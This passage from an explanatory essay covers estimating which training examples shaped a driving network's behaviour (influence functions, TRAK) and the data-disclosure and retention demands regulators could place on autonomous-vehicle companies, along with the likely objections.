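Aᵢ = f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₋ᵢ)

Here x is the scene, θ is the set of weights after training on all the examples, θ₋ᵢ is the set after training without example i, and f is the score for waiting. If Aᵢ is positive, example i raised that score.

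In a toy model, the score is the share of drivers who waited in the 20 night scenes, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Without one of the illegal passes, it would be 12 out of 19, or about 63%, so that example has an attribution of about −3 percentage points. If the company removes all eight illegal passes, the score rises by 40 points, to 100%. The eight separate effects add up to only about 25 points, so the effect of removing a group of examples can be larger than the sum of their individual effects.

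Exact attribution is hopelessly expensive for a real network. With 10 million examples and one day per training run, it would take about 27,000 years of computing. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, an older statistical method, to estimate the effect without retraining:

Aᵢ ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

N is the number of examples. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how the score changes with each weight, and ∇ℓᵢ does the same for the error on example i. H describes how the gradient of the average error changes with the weights. An example gets a large attribution if adjusting the weights to fit it would also shift the score for scene x.

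For a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so software can only approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a smooth valley in the error, which is rarely true of deep networks. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates worked well for shallow networks but were often wrong for deeper ones.

Newer methods do better. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues presented in 2023, combines estimates from a handful of trained networks and performed as well as methods that need thousands. Researchers test such methods by training networks on random subsets of the data and comparing their outputs with the predicted ones. The predictions are useful but far from perfect, and most of this work has been on image classifiers and language models. Many driving systems are trained in several stages, which complicates the analysis. If a small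 network in the car learned from a larger one, the examples that shaped its behaviour may be in the larger network's training data.

Attribution is therefore most useful for identifying training scenes that may have contributed to a fault. If the eight illegal passes rank near the top, the company can train three networks with them and three without, each from a different random start, and compare how often the networks wait. Six training runs are affordable for a company that retrains regularly. If the difference between the two groups is much larger than the differences within them, the eight scenes probably contributed to the fault. A regulator could reasonably ask for this experiment after a serious incident.

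### Four possible demands

Regulators could ask for data in several ways, which differ in who gets to see them and when.

| Demand | Who sees the data | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Cities and researchers can spot obvious gaps | Companies can keep it vague |
| Confidential file by slice | The approval authority | Targeted tests before the cars go on sale | It covers only slices that somebody listed |
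| Access after an incident | Investigators | A search for scenes like the one that went wrong | It comes after the harm |
| Retention of data and versions | Nobody, until an investigation | Rerunning and retraining the exact system | It prevents nothing by itself |

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies adapt for many tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". A summary of the specimen record at that level might read "10 million scenes from several US states, by day and night", which is true but hides every problem in the record. If the summary had fixed entries for states and bus types, a school district that runs short buses would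 learn that the company has no short buses in its data.

A confidential file can include numbers that a company would not want to publish. Annex IV would be a good template if the regulator added counts for each slice of the data. The regulator should choose some of the slices itself, after the company has finished collecting data, so that it can't prepare for them. This would also test whether the company can search its own data, which Tesla could not fully do for its FSD crashes.

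NHTSA has already asked Tesla for figures on training data, in a letter about poor visibility sent after crashes. In the EU, the amended AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and retain data. But according to the Future of Life Institute's text, these powers cover only systems under the office's supervision, which excludes AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Investigators of a driverless car would have to rely on vehicle law instead.

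Retention matters most for investigators, because nobody can recreate deleted data or overwritten weights. It need not cost much. If each of the 10 million scenes takes up 100 megabytes, the whole set takes up one petabyte, which costs $20,000 a month to store at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month. Successive releases share most of their scenes, so the company can store each scene once and keep a list of the scenes in each release. At two bytes each, a billion weights take up only about 2 gigabytes.

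The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of each scene, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for one release take up 320 megabytes. If the company deposits them with the regulator when it releases the software, investigators can later check that they have received the original data. They would also need the training code and settings to repeat the training.

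A regulator that could make only one of these demands should probably choose data retention, with the power to see the data after an incident, although the file by slice is better for preventing incidents.

### Objections

Companies will object that their data are trade secrets. Driving data are expensive to collect, and a competitor could work out from even a table of counts where a company plans to launch next. This is a good reason to keep detailed files confidential, but regulators could still see them, since they already receive confidential engineering documents. A count of buses by state also reveals far less than the recordings do, and the public summary can leave out cities where the company doesn't yet operate.

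Privacy is a harder problem, because street recordings show faces, number plates and, around school buses, children. The file by slice contains no images, so the problem is mainly how long companies keep the recordings and who can open them. Companies can restrict access and set a date for deletion. Blurred copies protect people better, but if the network learned from the originals, investigators can't repeat its training exactly with the copies. If a company has to delete a scene at someone's request, it can keep the scene's fingerprint and a note of the deletion, so that investigators at least know what is missing.

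Some safety checks need sensitive data. For example, engineers need recordings in which visible disabilities are labelled to test whether a network detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians. Article 4a allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but it isn't among the articles that Article 2(2) applies to vehicles. It also requires developers to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which would conflict with a duty to keep it for investigators. Regulators writing a rule for vehicles would have to decide which duty takes priority.

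Many developers also build on pretrained networks and don't know what those networks learned from. Nvidia's Alpamayo, for instance, contains a language model. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them the type and origin of the training data. That information won't include how many school buses appear in the data. The carmaker can record such counts as "unknown", which is useful to an assessor, and test the finished system more heavily in the situations they cover. It should use test scenes recorded after the pretrained network was finished, since older ones may have been in that network's training data.

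The last objection is that safety rules should be technology-neutral, specifying how a car must perform and leaving the method to the manufacturer. A planner made of hand-written rules has no training data to report, and developers may train networks very differently in ten years. Article 10 partly answers this. For systems that don't learn from data, its requirements apply only to the test data, so the same rule can cover both kinds of planner. Performance tests alone would be enough if regulators could run enough of them, but for rare scenes they often can't, as the 20 clean nights show.

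The objection is much stronger against a fixed minimum number of examples. If a rule required 500 night scenes, a company could comply by filming one parked bus from 500 angles. Regulators would do better to require companies to report the counts and explain the gaps, and then use those reports to choose their own tests.
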